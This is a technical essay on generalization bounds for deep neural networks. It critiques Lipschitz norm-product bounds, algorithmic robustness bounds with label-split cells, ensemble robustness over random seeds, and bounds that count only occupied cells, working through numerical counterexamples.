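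*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives another reason why the norm product, which it calls arguably the most popular bound for large networks in practice, can be too large. The product is valid for every activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, so it doesn't use the fact that common ones never slope downwards. For example, take a network that computes $\phi(x)+\phi(-x)$ from a single input. Its two weight matrices each have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the norm product is 2. If $\phi$ is the absolute value, the output is $2|x|$ and the product is exact. But if $\phi$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is $|x|$ and the product is twice the true constant.

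A factor of two per pair of layers compounds quickly with depth. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared norm products with the largest gradient norm they found across the training inputs. The gradient norm at an input is the network's rate of change in the steepest direction. The largest of these is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, because the network may be steeper elsewhere.

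In their smallest experiment, they could check the slope nearly everywhere. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 45 points in a plane, in three overlapping classes. The steepest slope at a training point was 135.8, and the steepest among a million points spread over the whole square was 144.2. The norm product was 389.1, less than three times the steepest slope they found.

For ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, the norm product was around $10^{27}$ before training. By the end of training, it was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope measured at any of 200,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A vision transformer, another common type of image network, has no such product because its attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

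Khromov and Singh checked whether the measured slopes had missed much steeper places. In a smaller network, ResNet18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes. The slopes at these blended images were higher overall, but by less than a factor of two. Adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 also raised the measured maximum only slightly. It seems very likely that most of the 40 orders of magnitude comes from the formula and not from the network. However, no finite sample can rule out a steeper point elsewhere, so the theorem's guarantee is lost if the measured value is used in it.

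A guaranteed bound can be much lower if it covers only a small region. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, calculate how much each unit's input can vary within a given ball of network inputs, and use this to limit the slope of that unit's activation function. They combine these limits layer by layer into an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant within the ball. For a randomly generated 30-layer network, the norm product was $3.07\times10^{10}$, while the slope at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As they shrank the ball, their bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the slope at the centre.

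That network was random, and a trained one gave a smaller improvement. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, with a penalty on steep slopes. It classified at least 98% of the test images correctly and had a norm product of 236. They used local and global constants to certify a distance around each test image within which the prediction cannot change. This distance is inversely proportional to the constant, and the local constants made it 6.14 times larger on average. The local constants also varied more from image to image as the balls became smaller, so a single constant for the whole space describes most of it poorly.

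Than and colleagues mention an estimate of $L$ of order $10^{40}$ for VGG-19, a 19-layer image network. They say that earlier bounds need an $L$ that covers every network in a family. Xu and Mannor's statement needs only the trained network's own constant, because it lets the constant depend on the training set. In principle, calculating that constant accurately would therefore avoid much of the $10^{40}$.

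Even with an exact global Lipschitz constant, the bound would still depend on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. In Khromov and Singh's small experiment, the slope was steepest near the decision boundary and lower elsewhere. If we assume a slope of 144.2 in every cell, limiting the change in output to 0.1 requires cells less than 0.0007 wide, and more than 400 million square cells to cover the 10-by-10 square, although larger cells would be enough for most of it.

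### A tall spike on a tiny interval

Than and colleagues give an example in which a single narrow region makes the bound vacuous for a continuous loss. The target $y^*(x)$ equals a large constant $\mu$ for $x$ between 0 and $\nu$, where $\nu$ is much smaller than $1/\mu^2$. Elsewhere it follows a continuous function $f$ whose values are much smaller than $\mu$. They suggest that a measurement error might produce such a spike, and note that solutions to some equations in physics also have jumps.

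The learner must choose a continuous function $h$, and the loss is the absolute difference $|h(x)-y^*(x)|$. If inputs are uniform between $-B$ and $B$, then ignoring the spike adds about $\mu\nu/2B$ to the expected loss. Because $\nu$ is much smaller than $1/\mu^2$, this amount shrinks towards 0 as the spike gets taller, so $h$ can have a very low average loss. But the robustness term grows in proportion to $\mu$.

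The robustness term is large because $h$ is continuous while $y^*$ jumps at 0. Immediately to the left of 0 the correct output is about $f(0)$, and at 0 it is $\mu$, but $h$ has nearly the same value at both places. The two losses must therefore add up to at least about $\mu-f(0)$, so one of them is at least about $\mu/2$. If that point shares a cell with a training example that $h$ fits well, the cell's robustness level is about $\mu/2$ or more. Than and colleagues explain the large term by saying that $h$ approximates $y^*$ well and therefore shares its jump. That explanation is incomplete because the term measures changes in the loss, and a function that followed the spike perfectly would have no loss anywhere.

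For example, suppose inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, $f$ is 0 everywhere, and the spike has height 100 and width 0.00001. If the learner chooses $h(x)=0$, its loss is 100 on the spike and 0 elsewhere. A new input lands on the spike with probability 0.000005, so the expected loss is 0.0005.

Suppose we divide the inputs into 1,000 cells of width 0.002 and draw 1,000,000 training examples. The cell with the spike contains about 1,000 examples, nearly all with a loss of 0, but the loss at the spike reaches 100, so $\epsilon(S)=100$. The largest possible loss is also 100, so the uncertainty term is $0.037 \times 100 = 3.7$. The bound on the average loss is therefore about 103.7, even though the average loss is 0.0005 and no loss can exceed 100.

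Narrower cells do not necessarily help. With 100,000 cells of width 0.00002, the spike fills half of one cell, which still contains about ten training examples. Some of them will almost certainly lie outside the spike, so $\epsilon(S)$ is still 100. The uncertainty term rises to 37, which brings the bound to 137. The spike leaves $\epsilon(S)$ unaffected only if its cell contains no training examples, which is unlikely whenever there are enough examples per cell to keep the uncertainty term small.

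The spike also increases the uncertainty term, which contains the largest possible loss. In the version with 1,000 cells, this term is 3.7, more than 7,000 times the expected loss. Weighting each cell by its share of the training examples would remove most of the 100 in the robustness term, but it would not reduce the uncertainty term.

Three cells would be enough if they were the inputs below the spike, the spike itself and the inputs above it. The loss of $h$ is constant within each cell, so $\epsilon(S)=0$ and the bound falls to about 0.37. But the theorem requires the cells to be fixed in advance, so the theorist would have to know exactly where the spike was before seeing any training data.

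## Is the bound vacuous even for the best possible classifier?

The classifiers discussed so far made mistakes that a better model might have avoided. *Gentle robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024, first version) argues that robustness bounds are vacuous even for the best possible classifier. If so, better training could not make the bound informative. The argument works for cells based on inputs alone but fails for label-split cells, which Xu and Mannor use for large-margin classifiers, support vector machines and majority voting.

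### Overlapping classes

Classes overlap when the same input can come with different labels. Every classifier then makes some mistakes. For example, two patients can have identical test results although only one of them is ill, and a classifier must give both the same answer. The Bayes-optimal classifier (or Bayes classifier) gives each input its most probable label, so no classifier has a lower error rate. We usually can't build it, because we would need to know $P$, but it is a useful test case because if a bound is vacuous even for the Bayes classifier, the reason can't be that the model is poor.

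Suppose 1% of patients have ambiguous test results, and half of these patients are ill. The Bayes classifier is right about everyone else and wrong about half of the ambiguous cases, so its error rate is 0.5%. If cells are based on inputs alone, any cell that includes an ambiguous result contains both an ill patient and a healthy patient with that result. The classifier is right about one and wrong about the other, so the cell's local robustness level is 1. With 10,000 training examples, some will almost certainly fall in such cells, so $\epsilon(S)=1$ and the bound is above 1.

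This argument applies to every classifier, since any classifier must give the two patients the same answer. Smaller cells don't help, because even a cell that contained only one ambiguous test result would hold both patients.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem that Than and colleagues state is broader, because it covers every way of dividing up the examples. Let $O$ be the overlapping area, the set of examples where classes overlap, and suppose that it has positive probability. According to the theorem, the error rate of the Bayes classifier $h^*$ is at most $P(O)$, and its 0-1 loss takes both values within $O$. Moreover, for any division of $O$ into finitely many parts $O_1,\dots,O_N$,

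$$\sup_{k}\ \sup_{z,z'\in O_k}|\ell(h^*,z)-\ell(h^*,z')|=1.$$

At least one cell always contains both correct and incorrect predictions. Than and colleagues conclude that choosing better cells cannot stop the bound from being vacuous.

Their proof takes two nearby points in $O$ with different labels. If the classifier gives both points the same answer, it is right about one and wrong about the other, so the losses differ by 1. This proves the claim about $O$ as a whole. The claim about its parts also requires the two points to lie in the same part. Such points exist if the parts depend only on inputs, because one can take a single input with each of its possible labels. But Xu and Mannor's cells can also depend on labels, so two examples with nearby inputs, or even the same input, can be in different cells.

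For any fixed classifier, some division makes the displayed supremum 0. If one cell holds the examples the classifier gets right and another holds those it gets wrong, the loss is constant in each. This division isn't allowed for a trained model, because the cells would depend on the training set, but it is allowed for the Bayes classifier, which depends only on $P$. A theorist who doesn't know $P$ couldn't draw these cells, but the division is still valid, and the theorem is supposed to cover every valid division.

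The definition of $O$ has a separate problem. For an example $s=(x,y)$ and a classifier $g$, Than and colleagues define the margin as the greatest distance within which $g$ gives every input the label $y$:

$$\gamma(s,g)=\sup\{\nu:\ \|x-x'\|\le\nu\ \Rightarrow\ g(x')=y\ \text{ for all } x'\}.$$

They then take the supremum of this margin over all measurable classifiers $g$ (in practice, every classifier one could write down) and define $O$ as the set of examples where it is zero. One of those classifiers outputs $y$ everywhere, which makes the margin of $(x,y)$ infinite. The supremum is therefore infinite for every example, so $O$ is empty and the theorem's condition that $P(O)>0$ never holds. Excluding constant classifiers would not help, because a classifier could output $y$ in a small ball around $x$ and something else further away, which still gives a positive margin.

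This problem is easy to fix by defining $O$ directly as the set of inputs that can have more than one label, as the patient example does. Than and colleagues clearly intend this meaning. But the new definition does not fix the claim about every possible division. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they still describe existing bounds as vacuous for the Bayes classifier and unable to converge to its true error.

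### A counterexample with two cells

Suppose every input has label 1 with probability 0.9 and label 0 otherwise. The classes overlap everywhere, so $P(O)=1$. The Bayes classifier always predicts 1 and has an error rate of 0.1. If 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples have label 0, its training loss is also 0.1.

If a single cell contains all the examples, the classifier is right on some and wrong on others, and $\epsilon(S)=1$. If one cell holds the examples with label 1 and another holds those with label 0, the classifier is always right in one and always wrong in the other. The loss is then constant within each cell, so $\epsilon(S)=0$. For $\delta=0.01$, Xu and Mannor's theorem gives:

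| Cells | Robustness term | Uncertainty term | Bound with 10,000 examples | Bound with 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell for everything | 1 | 0.033 | 1.133 | 1.103 |
| Two label-split cells | 0 | 0.035 | 0.135 | 0.103 |

The uncertainty terms are for 10,000 examples. When the cells are split by label, the bound converges to the true error rate of 0.1 as the training set grows, contrary to the claim in the abstract. The cell in which the classifier is always wrong doesn't loosen the bound, because the training loss already includes those errors.

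We can group examples into cells by label, even though the classifier has to predict the label of a new example. Only the proof uses the cells, and calculating the loss requires the label anyway. The grouping rule is also allowed because we can choose it before seeing the training data.

Kawaguchi and colleagues mainly used cells based on inputs alone in their experiments, and they call this the "default option" in Xu and Mannor's paper. That description doesn't fit Xu and Mannor's classification examples. Kawaguchi and colleagues were comparing the total number of cells with the number of occupied ones, and $\epsilon(S)$ was the same in both bounds, so the discrepancy made little difference to them. But it matters a great deal for determining whether $\epsilon(S)$ is 0 or 1.

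Their sharper uncertainty terms also give non-vacuous bounds in this example. The simpler one gives 0.186, which is worse than the original because its advantage comes from having many empty cells, and here there are none. The more detailed one uses the average loss in each cell and gives 0.112. These averages are usually unknown, but here they must be 0 and 1 because the loss is constant within each cell. For comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.115, and it applies directly because the Bayes classifier does not depend on the training set.

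Than and colleagues have their own remedy for the Bayes classifier, which is to weight each cell's robustness level by its share of the training examples. They use one cell for $O$ and one for everything else. The level is 1 in $O$ and 0 elsewhere, so the weighted sum is just the share of training examples that fall in $O$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ (for $\delta$ not extremely small), this share is at most

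$$P(O)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the patients, where $P(O)=0.01$, this is 0.033 with 10,000 examples, down from 1. But in the current example $P(O)=1$, so weighting leaves the sum at 1 and the bound is still vacuous. Splitting by label removes the whole term in this case.

### Majority voting

One might object that the Bayes classifier is a strange test of a theorem about learning, since nobody trained it. Xu and Mannor's majority-vote method, which gives each of $K$ regions of inputs its most common training label, answers this objection. (Ties go to one label chosen beforehand, and so do regions with no training examples.)

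Xu and Mannor show that this method is $(2K,0)$-robust, because splitting each region by label makes the robustness term zero. The result holds for any loss that depends only on the label and the prediction, such as one that penalises a missed illness more than a false alarm. It also holds for every training set, however much the classes overlap.

On the problem in which 90% of labels are 1, with 100 equally likely regions and 10,000 training examples, this method gives each region about 100 votes, of which about 10 are for label 0. Label 0 would need about 50 votes to win a region, which practically never happens, so the method learns the Bayes classifier. With 200 cells, the uncertainty term is 0.169 and the bound is about 0.269. With a million examples, the bound falls to 0.117. Xu and Mannor's 2010 paper therefore already contained a learning method for which their bound converges to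 the lowest possible error rate on this problem.

### Decision boundaries that cross a cell

Majority voting has a big advantage over other methods here because its predictions can change only at the edges of the regions, which the theorist chooses before training. A neural network's decision boundary depends on training, and there is no reason for it to follow those edges.

Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and that label 1 has probability 0.9 above 0.537 and 0.1 below it. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 above 0.537 and 0 below, and errs 10% of the time. Divide the inputs into 100 equal regions and split each by label, again with 10,000 training examples. The decision boundary passes through the region from 0.53 to 0.54. Among examples in this region with label 1, the classifier gets those above 0.537 right and those below wrong. About 100 training examples fall in the region,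 so $\epsilon(S)=1$ and the bound is 1.269. If the region's upper edge were at 0.537 instead of 0.54, $\epsilon(S)$ would be 0 and the bound would be 0.269.

So the bound can be vacuous for the Bayes classifier even with label-split cells, and it probably will be for an ordinary choice of cells whenever that classifier has a decision boundary. Than and colleagues are right on this point. Their practical diagnosis doesn't depend on the theorem. Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2026), in *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models*, also attribute a substantial part of the vacuousness to the robustness term, particularly under 0-1 loss.

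The problem can arise even without overlap. Suppose the label is always 1 above 0.537 and always 0 below, so the Bayes classifier has an error rate of zero. Xu and Mannor's supremum covers every pair of input and label in a cell, including pairs that never occur. The input 0.535 with label 1 is such a pair, and it counts as an error because the classifier predicts 0. If the space of examples includes it, $\epsilon(S)$ is still 1. Excluding impossible pairs from the space avoids this, but requires knowing which pairs are impossible.

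The theorist could respond by preparing many divisions before training and using whichever one matches the decision boundary. In one dimension, this loosens the bound only slightly. If the learner can place its boundary at only 10,000 positions, the theorist can prepare a division for each. The theorem then holds for all of them at once if $\ln(10{,}000/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$, which raises the bound from 0.269 to 0.275.

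The same approach fails for a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Preparing a matching division for every setting would make $\epsilon(S)$ zero, but with 10,000 examples the uncertainty term alone would be about 67. That term would be large because it accounts for every model that training might have picked, which robustness bounds avoid by considering only the trained model. Without matching divisions, $\epsilon(S)$ is zero only if the decision boundary stays out of every occupied cell, as it does for a classifier with a large enough margin around its training examples.

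## How randomness in training enters the worst case

The decision boundary may avoid every occupied cell in one training run and cross one in the next. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights and adjusts them after each small batch of training examples, taken in random order. Some methods add more randomness, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. All these choices depend on the seed, a number the user gives the random number generator. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds can have nearly the same error rate but err on different inputs.

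Xu and Mannor's definition leaves no room for a seed, because it treats a learning algorithm as a mapping that returns one model for each training set. Than and colleagues argue that for a stochastic algorithm the robustness term must therefore cover every seed as well as every cell. Let $h_{S,r}$ be the network that seed $r$ produces, and let $\epsilon(h,S)$ be the largest local robustness level of a network $h$ in any occupied cell. The robustness term is then

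$$\sup_r\ \epsilon(h_{S,r},S).$$

Than and colleagues object that this quantity is intractable, and that one poor run raises it for all the others. Both objections are correct. A 32-bit seed can take about 4.3 billion values, and each would need its own training run and search of the occupied cells. Suppose 5% of runs produce a network with a faulty cell. The chance that 100 independent runs include at least one such network is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The supremum covers every possible run, so under 0-1 loss a single faulty network makes it 1, even for someone who trained only one network and got a good one.

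### Does the theorem need every seed?

Randomness in training does not enter the worst case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cells' shares of the training set differ from their true probabilities by at most $\lambda$ in total, where $\lambda$ is the square root in the theorem. This event does not involve the model.

When it happens, the rest of the derivation works for any network $h$: the frequency part of its gap is at most $M\lambda$, and the within-cell part is at most $\epsilon(h,S)$. Therefore

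$$\Pr_S\Big\{|L_P(h)-L_S(h)|\le\epsilon(h,S)+M\lambda\ \text{ for every } h\Big\}\ge 1-\delta.$$

The words "for every $h$" are inside the probability statement, so a representative training set makes the inequality true for all networks at once, including every network that any seed could produce. One can therefore apply the inequality to the network that training returned, using that network's own robustness term, and ignore the other runs.

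For example, suppose a laboratory trains 100 networks on 50,000 examples, with 1,000 cells and $\delta=0.01$, and five of the networks have a faulty occupied cell. Taking the supremum over seeds gives every network a vacuous bound of 1.167 on its gap. Using each network's own robustness term gives a bound of 0.167 for the 95 networks without such a cell and 1.167 for the other five. All 100 of these bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 99%.

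The laboratory can even pick the network with the lowest bound without increasing the uncertainty term, because that term already covers every possible group of cells, however many networks there are. Choosing among networks usually does increase the penalty. If the laboratory picked the best of 100 networks on a validation set of 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality would have to cover all 100, which would raise the penalty from 0.015 to 0.021.

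(This may look like uniform convergence, since the inequality holds for all models together. But uniform convergence gives every model the same penalty, set by the worst of them, while here each model has its own.)

Kawaguchi and colleagues replace the factor $M$ with the trained model's largest loss, and write that Xu and Mannor's approach requires analysing the whole class of models. This is true of Xu and Mannor's theorem as stated, but their proof uses the trained model's own largest loss until the last step, which substitutes $M$. The substitution makes almost no difference under 0-1 loss. It matters for cross-entropy, a common training loss with no upper limit, because a single network's largest loss can be finite even when no finite $M$ covers all networks.

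The sharper uncertainty terms that Kawaguchi and colleagues derive also hold regardless of the random seed. The proof first bounds the difference between each cell's probability and its share of the training data, simultaneously for all $K$ cells, and only then multiplies by the local average losses. Those losses can therefore depend on the trained network in any way.

The supremum over seeds comes from one reading of the definition, and the bound doesn't require it. It would make sense for certifying a training procedure in advance, for every network it might produce. Once a network has been trained, its seed is no longer uncertain. This argument does not remove the supremum over inputs, because the network's future inputs are still uncertain.

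Removing the seeds also helps little with real networks. In Than and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, each network's own robustness term was already 1. Nuhu and colleagues object that existing bounds ignore differences between regions of the input space, and this problem remains even with a single network.

### Averaging over runs

Several years before Than and colleagues raised the problem of seeds, Feng, Zahavy and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness of Deep Learning Algorithms*, proposed averaging over runs. They call an algorithm ensemble robust if one can divide the space of examples into $K$ cells so that, for every training set $S$ and every training example $s$ in a cell $C_i$,

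$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{z\in C_i}|\ell(h_{S,r},s)-\ell(h_{S,r},z)|\Big]\le\epsilon_{\text{ens}}.$$

The definition still takes a worst case over the points of the cell separately for each run, then averages these worst cases over the algorithm's internal randomness. This average must be small for every training example.

This order can make a large difference. Suppose every run leaves exactly one of 1,000 cells faulty, and each cell is equally likely to be the faulty one. A network's robustness term is then 1 if its faulty cell contains a training example. But the fault falls in any given training example's cell in only one run in 1,000, so $\epsilon_{\text{ens}}=0.001$. If the same occupied cell were faulty in every run, $\epsilon_{\text{ens}}$ would be 1 and averaging would not help. I expect many cells of real networks to be closer to this second case, because every good classifier has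 to place a boundary somewhere between two neighbouring classes.

A lemma in Feng and colleagues' appendix shows what the average buys. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

$$\mathbb{E}_r\,|L_P(h_{S,r})-L_S(h_{S,r})|\le\epsilon_{\text{ens}}+M\lambda.$$

The proof follows Xu and Mannor's, and averages each training example's largest change in loss over the training runs. When the fault moves from run to run, with 50,000 training examples and $\delta=0.01$, the average gap is at most 0.168, although the bound for each network separately is 1.167.

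Markov's inequality turns this into a statement about one randomly chosen run, because it implies that a non-negative quantity exceeds 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. The within-cell part is at most 0.001 on average, so it exceeds 0.1 in at most 1% of runs. The uncertainty term of 0.167 holds for all runs at once. At least 99% of runs therefore have a gap of at most $0.1+0.167=0.267$.

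### The main theorem and the role of variance

Feng and colleagues' main theorem looks quite different from their lemma. It states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the training set and the run,

$$|L_P(h)-L_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{M\epsilon_{\text{ens}}}{\delta}+\frac{2M^2}{\delta n}}.$$

The theorem is false as stated because its bound omits the number of cells, $K$. Feng and colleagues explain that $\epsilon_{\text{ens}}$ hides the dependence on $K$, but it can't always do so. Suppose there are a million equally likely examples, each in its own cell, and the algorithm builds a lookup table from 10,000 training examples that is right on those and wrong on all others. The loss can't vary within a cell that contains only one point, so $\epsilon_{\text{ens}}=0$. With $\delta=0.01$, the theorem then limits the gap to 0.141, but the true gap is at least 0.99. This example doesn't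 contradict Xu and Mannor's theorem, because its uncertainty term is about 11.8 with a million cells.

A second theorem restores the uncertainty term and brings in the variation between runs. Its bound is $\epsilon_{\text{ens}}+\alpha/\sqrt{2\delta}+M\lambda$, where $\alpha$ limits the variance, across runs, of the largest change in loss around a training example. The units don't match. If one doubled every loss, the variance would quadruple while the other terms doubled, so $\alpha$ has to limit a standard deviation. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean, gives a version that does hold. If the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

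$$|L_P(h)-L_S(h)|\le\epsilon_{\text{ens}}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\delta}+M\lambda.$$

This helps when a continuous loss behaves similarly in every run. If $\epsilon_{\text{ens}}=0.1$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, the first two terms come to 0.2, whereas Markov's inequality would give 10. It helps less under 0-1 loss, where the largest change is either 0 or 1. If the largest change is 1 in one run out of a thousand, its standard deviation is about 0.032, and the bound comes to 0.484, compared with 0.267 from Markov's inequality.

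Low average sensitivity and low variance between runs are not equivalent, although Feng and colleagues describe them that way. An algorithm whose networks are all equally sensitive has zero variance and an $\epsilon_{\text{ens}}$ of 1. Elsewhere in the paper they describe a trade-off, which seems more accurate. An algorithm with no variance is effectively deterministic, and adversarial examples make its robustness term large. With some variance, different runs can be sensitive in different places, which lowers the average but makes the variance term larger.

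The paper's third theorem applies the idea to dropout in a network with $L$ layers. It assumes that changing the random choices in one layer never changes the loss on any example by more than $L^{-3/4}$. For 0-1 loss and more than one layer, this assumption rules out any change in whether a prediction is right. The theorem also adds a term $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/L}$, which at $\delta=0.01$ is 0.96 for ten layers and falls below 0.1 only with more than 900 layers.

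### What the experiments measured

Feng and colleagues did not aim for tight guarantees. Their experiments on MNIST ask whether ensemble robustness tracks performance on new images.

The first experiment compared a deterministic network with one drawn at random from ten training runs, using four small architectures. With the smallest architecture, which had two hidden layers of 100 units, the deterministic network misclassified 0.84% of ordinary test images and 2.1% of adversarially perturbed ones. The randomly drawn network misclassified 0.85% and 0.86%. With three hidden layers of 200 units, perturbation raised the deterministic network's error from 0.38% to 1.54%, while the random network's error went from 0.38% to 0.35%.

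Feng and colleagues conclude that robustness should be judged over a population of networks. Their definition requires a new search for the worst point in each run. Such a search should fool a randomly drawn network about as often as the deterministic one, since the same procedure trained both. But the random networks' errors hardly rose, and in two of the four cases they were below the ordinary test error, so the perturbations were most likely designed for a different network. If so, the results are some evidence that sensitive points move between runs. That isn't enough to make $\epsilon_{\text{ens}}$ small, because the maximum over a cell stays the same when a sensitive point moves within that cell.

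The larger experiment compared seven training methods on three convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Three of the methods were forms of adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images as well. These are the test errors for five of the seven:

| Training method | Network I | Network II | Network III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 0.89% | 3.77% | 2.19% |
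| The same with dropout | 0.78% | 2.39% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial training (three versions) | 0.65–0.67% | 1.09–1.96% | 0.70–0.85% |

On Network I, the adversarially trained networks also had the lowest measured sensitivity at every perturbation size. In a further test on Network II, with 30 runs per method, the methods whose sensitivity varied less between runs were more accurate.

Feng and colleagues estimated sensitivity by finding the training example with the largest change in loss in each of ten runs and averaging those ten maxima. The definition instead averages over runs for each example before taking the largest value, so they were measuring the average of the ordinary robustness terms. For the moving fault, their estimate would be close to 1 if the search found the faults, although $\epsilon_{\text{ens}}$ is 0.001. Their search also used a linear approximation within a fixed distance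 of each example, so it could have missed larger changes elsewhere in the cell. The results suggest that less sensitive training methods generalise better on MNIST, but they don't test the benefit of averaging that the definition was meant to capture.

A 2018 workshop version, *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms*, reports a strong correlation between ensemble robustness and generalisation. Its abstract requires sensitivity to be "bounded in average over training examples", which is weaker than bounding it for every example. The lemma's proof needs only this weaker condition because it averages over the training examples. With this averaging, a single faulty cell no longer determines the whole term, even for one network, so averaging over runs is no longer essential. Than and colleagues' later weighted bounds use this averaging over examples for individual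 trained models.

### One deployed network

Than and colleagues also object that an average over random models gives little information about one fixed model. If 99 runs out of 100 have a gap of 0 and the other has a gap of 0.9, the average gap is 0.009, far below the gap of the one bad network. The same limitation applies to Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for randomly perturbed networks.

The objection is weaker if the user draws one run at random. A statement that holds for 99% of runs then gives 99% confidence in the network drawn, much as $\delta$ does for the training set. But people often train several networks and keep the one that looks best. For example, one run in 100 might memorise its training examples and reach a training loss of 0, while the other 99 have a training loss of 0.01. Choosing the lowest training loss would then always pick the bad run. A bound that uses the chosen network's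 own robustness term remains valid after such a choice.

Averages over runs also take many runs to estimate. If 1% of runs are bad, ten runs will all be good about 90% of the time, and it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. For a downloaded network, there may be no other runs, whereas $\epsilon(h,S)$ depends only on the network, the cells and the training set.

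## Why smaller cells do not solve the problem

A theorist can freely choose only the cells among the things that determine a trained network's robustness term. Smaller cells could reduce this term by separating a sensitive region from the training examples around it. But the uncertainty term in Xu and Mannor's theorem grows with the square root of the number of cells, and a fine division of the space of images has an astronomical number of them. Kawaguchi and colleagues found an uncertainty term that depends mainly on the number of cells that contain training examples. It can be far smaller, but using it leaves the robustness term $\epsilon(S)$ unchanged.

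### How the number of cells grows

Scale each pixel's brightness to lie between 0 and 1, and cut that range into ten intervals. An image of one grey pixel then has 10 possible cells, and each further pixel multiplies the number by 10. The last column gives the number of training examples that would bring Xu and Mannor's uncertainty term down to 0.1, for 0-1 loss and $\delta=0.01$:

| Image size | Pixels | Cells | Training examples needed |
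|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 10 | 2,300 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.4 million |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | $10^9$ | $1.4\times10^{11}$ |
| 28 × 28 (MNIST) | 784 | $10^{784}$ | $1.4\times10^{786}$ |

These cells depend only on the inputs, and splitting them by label multiplies their number by the number of classes. Even a much coarser grid, with two intervals per pixel, has about $10^{236}$ cells for MNIST images.

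Changing the shape of the cells would not help. Suppose no cell is wider than $w$ in any pixel. Each cell then fills at most a fraction $w^{784}$ of the space, so 10,000 cells can cover the space only if $w\ge 10{,}000^{-1/784}\approx 0.988$. Any division of the space into 10,000 cells therefore has a cell that spans nearly the whole range from black to white in some pixel.

For a continuous loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, smaller cells reduce the robustness term, which is at most $L\gamma$ for cells of width $\gamma$. But in $d$ dimensions the uncertainty term grows in proportion to $\gamma^{-d/2}$. Even at the best cell width, the sum of the two terms shrinks only as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, so halving it requires $2^{d+2}$ times as much data. That is 16 times as much in two dimensions and about $4\times10^{236}$ times as much for an MNIST image.

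Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that part may have far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* considers inputs on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface, where about $2(2C/\gamma)^k$ label-split cells are enough for two classes, with $\gamma$ the margin and $C$ a constant that describes the surface. If $2C/\gamma=10$, the count is about 20,000 for a four-dimensional surface and 20 billion for a ten-dimensional one. But to use this smaller count, the theorist would have to know the surface before seeing the training data.

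### Counting only the occupied cells

Kawaguchi and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the training data to determine how many cells matter. They report that Agrawal and Jia claimed an improvement on $\sqrt K$ in 2017, but that Qian and colleagues refuted the claim in 2020 and proved a lower limit that also grows as $\sqrt K$. That limit applies to the worst-case distribution, so a bound that uses the training data can still be tighter for other distributions.

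Let $T$ be the number of occupied cells and $\zeta$ the trained model's largest loss, which is at most 1 under 0-1 loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_P(h_S)\le L_S(h_S)+\epsilon(S)+\zeta\left[(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right].$$

The number of occupied cells replaces $K$, which now appears only inside a logarithm. The robustness term is unchanged.

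The improvement comes from a new inequality for multinomial counts, which are the numbers of times that $n$ independent draws produce each of $K$ outcomes. Xu and Mannor's inequality has to cover all $2^K$ groups of cells, which is why their term contains $K\ln 2$. Kawaguchi and colleagues treat the cells one at a time, so they need to cover only $K$ events, which contributes $\ln K$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every cell satisfies

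$$p_i-\frac{n_i}{n}\le\sqrt{\frac{2p_i\ln(K/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Multiplying by the local average losses and adding up the cells gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^K a_i\Big(p_i-\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)\le\Big(\sum_{i=1}^K a_i\sqrt{p_i}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If all cells are equally likely, the square roots $\sqrt{p_i}$ add up to $\sqrt K$ and there is no gain. If one cell has nearly all the probability, they can add up to little more than 1.

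The probabilities are unknown, so the proof needs another step. For the occupied cells, the square roots add up to at most $\sqrt T$. Bounding the empty cells one by one would bring back a term of about $\sqrt{K-T}$, so Kawaguchi and colleagues bound their combined probability instead. The occupied cells' shares of the training set add up to exactly 1. If their probabilities add up to 0.97, the shares exceed the probabilities by 0.03 in total, which is also the combined probability of the empty cells. Bounding the excess in the occupied cells therefore also bounds the combined probability of the empty cells, however many there are.

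(The published proof has a slip at this point. Its own inequality supports an excess twice as large as the one it goes on to use for the more likely cells. Correcting this changes $\sqrt2+1$ to $\sqrt2+2$ and raises the term by at most 41%. The figures below use the published constant.)

The new term is small only if few cells are occupied. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that this happens when the cells' probabilities fall quickly. Rank the cells from most to least likely, and suppose that the $k$-th has probability at most $Ce^{-(k/\beta)^\alpha}$ for some constants $C$, $\beta$ and $\alpha\ge1$. If there are at least eight training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

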